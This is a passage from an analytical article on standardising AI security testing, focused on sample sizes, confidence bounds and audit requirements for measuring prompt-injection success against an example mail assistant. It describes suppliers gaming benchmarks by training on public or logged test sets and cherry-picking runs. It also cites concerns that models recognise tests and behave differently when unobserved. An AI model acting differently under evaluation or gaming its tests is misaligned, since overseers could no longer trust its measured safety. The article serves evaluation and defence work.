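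MLCommons has also worked on getting benchmark scores to auditors. The white paper for version 0.5 of its jailbreak benchmark has one section linking the results to the records a company keeps under ISO/IEC 42001 and another on the minimum set of files an auditor needs.

A test written as code specifies details that a written requirement leaves open, because every tester who runs the same version sends the same prompts and applies the same scoring rule. The code could also set the number of runs and calculate the confidence bound. MLCommons argues that developers must keep measuring reliability because AI is probabilistic, but its plan doesn't specify a number of repeats or a margin of error.

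It raises the question of how many nines of reliability a vision system would need before a company trusts it to inspect an oil pipeline. By the rule of three, claiming 99.9% reliability at 95% confidence requires about 3,000 runs without a failure, and each additional nine requires ten times as many. A benchmark with a few thousand prompts therefore can't support a claim of 99.999%, even if the system passes every one.

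### Words, controls and measurements

The four proposals solve different problems, and none yet fixes a complete way to measure a failure rate:

| Proposal | Aligns vocabulary? | Lists controls? | Fixes a measurement with repeats and error bounds? |
|---|---|---|---|
| MOSAIC | Yes, its main aim | Links those in existing standards | No |
| SAFE | Not its aim | May recommend some after incidents | No, but it may publish reusable tests |
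| OWASP's AISVS | Only for its own requirements | Yes, 191 requirements | Requires some tests, but a draft of its chapter on attacks sets no number of runs |
| MLCommons' plan | Not its aim | Relies on ISO/IEC standards | Fixes prompts and scoring, but the plan sets no repeats or error bounds |

Some companies have proposed their own numbers. In a study of attacks on 15 models, Cisco suggests blocking a release if certain attacks succeed at least three percentage points more often than before. It based that threshold on the widest 95% interval among the models, which extended about three points on either side of the measured rate.

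Tying the threshold to the uncertainty is a good idea, but this threshold is a little too tight. The old and new rates are both uncertain, so if each has a margin of three points, the difference between them has a margin of about 4.2 points. With separate tests of that size, an unchanged version would appear at least three points worse about 8% of the time.

### One requirement, completed

A partly translated Japanese edition of the March 2026 draft, *C11 敵対的堅牢性と攻撃耐性 (Adversarial Robustness & Attack Resistance)*, contains a level 2 requirement that shows what is missing. The tester has to check that a program measures how often the system produces harmful content and reports any increase "beyond a defined threshold". (Version 1.0 may word or number this differently.)

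Suppose the supplier of the mail assistant counts a summary as harmful if it presents an attacker's account number as the one to pay. It sets the threshold at one percentage point. One tester sends 200 injections to the old version and 200 to the new one, while another sends 2,000 to each. Both have met the requirement as written, but they will often disagree:

| What really happened | Flagged with 200 runs per version | Flagged with 2,000 runs per version |
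|---|---|---|
| The rate stayed at 2% | 18% of the time | 1% of the time |
| The rate doubled from 2% to 4% | 67% of the time | 97% of the time |

About one time in three, the smaller test misses a doubling of the attack success rate from 2% to 4%. That doubling would raise an attacker's chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent tries from 18% to 34%.

Grader error adds to the problem. The grader in the earlier example, which catches 90% of failures and wrongly flags 2% of harmless outputs, would show the increase from 2% to 4% as an increase from 3.8% to 5.5%. If the supplier switched graders between the two tests, the measured rate could change even if the assistant hadn't.

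A usable version of the requirement for this assistant might read:

Testers should write 2,000 injections that nobody used in development. They should send each one once to the released version and once to the candidate, in the same week and with new random seeds. A person should check every summary that the grader flags and a random sample of the rest. Testers should block the candidate if its failure rate is more than one percentage point higher than the released version's. They should report both configurations, both counts and every comparison they started, including abandoned ones.

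As in any such test, the messages need to contain many different ideas, and the supplier needs both a fixed upper limit and a limit on each increase.

The same draft also has a level 3 requirement that a supplier could meet most easily by testing very little. It calls for attacks designed to defeat the system's own defences, which is a strong demand, but their purpose is to confirm "no measurable robustness loss across releases". Losses are harder to detect with fewer runs. With 20 runs per version, even an increase in the failure rate from 1% to 10% would be statistically significant less than 5% of the time. The draft would need to state what size of loss a test must be able to detect.

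### Whether to standardise now

According to SC World, former US national cyber director Chris Inglis called at Black Hat for government and industry to define standards for developing and using AI, reward responsible development and establish reasonable liability. His model is Project Glasswing, in which technology companies and government agencies got access to Claude Mythos to find and patch vulnerabilities before they became public.

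If the mail assistant sends a customer's invoice to a criminal, a court may have to decide whether the supplier took reasonable care, and it could compare the supplier's work with an agreed standard. But if the standard only listed controls, a supplier could escape liability by showing that it had every control on the list, even if nobody had measured the assistant's security. MLCommons also makes a commercial case for standards, arguing that companies won't let agents negotiate prices or handle sensitive data until they can trust the measurements.

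Evaluators are less sure that anyone knows how to make those measurements. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, published after the White House accord of September 2026, reports that the field has no uniform rules. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, said that people haven't worked out how to evaluate even the simplest AI effectively. Each step from a model to a whole system, and then to several agents, adds sources of variance. "It's a mess," she said. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how people might lose control of AI, said it is very hard to ensure that results are informative beyond the settings tested.

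Neither concludes that testing is useless. Mallen thinks there is now fairly strong evidence that current models aren't gaming their tasks to pursue some long-term goal. Conrad Stosz, who leads governance work at the research non-profit Transluce, considers evaluation results among the industry's best evidence on safety.

The speed of change is another reason to wait. Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic told the Black Hat audience that he expects the problems a year from now to be "very new and very different". The 2020 ISO/IEC report shows the risk of not waiting, because its definition of adversarial testing left out prompt injection, which became a central problem soon afterwards.

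These objections apply to some parts of a standard much more than to others. Nobody can yet list attacks that will represent next year's threats, or say how well a laboratory result predicts behaviour in a company's mailbox. However, the formula for a confidence interval has been settled since 1934, and a supplier can report its configuration, attempts and failures today. Stosz's own complaint that transparency is "quite poor overall" supports standardising reports now.

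AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several evaluation organisations have adopted, already does something similar for evaluators' working conditions. It includes questions about those conditions and about conflicts of interest. SecureBio, a non-profit that tests what models can do in biology, used it to disclose how it had tested OpenAI's Astra before release. According to the standard, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days. SecureBio had agreed on five, reduced the scope of its work and ended up with four. AEF-1 didn't get SecureBio more time, but the disclosure lets readers compare the time it had with the standard's figure.

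More computers can only partly make up for a short testing period. They can finish thousands of runs in a day, but people still need time to invent new attacks and check the grader. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, said outside evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a release. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, blames the short notice on AI companies' bargaining power and wants the law to require outside evaluations and specify how extensive they must be.

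A common method also needs independent evaluators to apply it, and they are scarce. Andrew Freedman, whose non-profit Fathom campaigns for independent verification, estimated that there are a few dozen evaluation organisations worldwide. Anthropic has given evaluators from the consulting company Accenture access similar to an employee's, but Accenture also works with Anthropic to promote its AI tools to businesses. A standard could require both companies to disclose that relationship alongside the results.

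### Tests that suppliers learn to pass

Even a well-designed measurement can become misleading once suppliers know its contents. Suppose a standard includes a public set of 1,000 injections, and 5% of them work on the mail assistant. The supplier trains the model on the set until only one injection still works. If 4% of new injections succeed, the assistant has hardly improved, but its published failure rate has fallen from 5% to 0.1%.

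MLCommons compares its plan with the crash tests of the New Car Assessment Program. It reports that the share of cars with a five-star safety rating in one large market rose over several decades from almost nothing to more than 86%. This increase shows how strongly a public score can influence manufacturers. But manufacturers can also earn stars by designing cars for the particular crashes in the test, so the ratings don't show how much safer the cars became. Injury rates on the road would be better evidence. The equivalent for the mail assistant is its failure rate on attacks that its supplier has never seen.

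The usual remedy is to keep the test set hidden. With 1,000 hidden injections, the supplier in the example would see about 40 failures instead of one. The laboratory also has to limit how often a supplier can take the test. Suppose a supplier submits ten versions, all with a true failure rate of 5%, to a hidden test of 200 injections. Each version would fail ten times on average, but the best one will typically fail only five or six times. If the supplier publishes only that result, the failure rate appears to be 3% or lower.

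Secrecy is also hard to maintain with hosted models, because the test messages pass through the provider's servers. A provider that keeps its logs could train on the injections in them, intentionally or not. A laboratory should therefore treat a hidden set as partly public after its first use and regularly replace some of it.

Renewing the set of attacks makes scores from different years harder to compare, since the new attacks may be stronger. To account for this, the laboratory can keep an unchanged copy of one assistant and run both sets on it. If that copy fails on 4% of the old set and 6% of the new one, the same increase in another assistant's score doesn't show that it has become less secure. The laboratory also needs enough runs to measure the difference between the two sets, and it can keep an unchanged copy only if it holds the model's weights or the provider still offers the old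 version.

Models can recognise tests even when the attacks are new. The OpenAI researcher Dan Selsam has written that developers are losing the ability to evaluate models in settings where the models believe nobody is watching. The March draft of OWASP's standard requires an assessment of whether a model behaves differently under test at level 3. A supplier could leave that assessment out at level 2, which OWASP recommends for most production systems.
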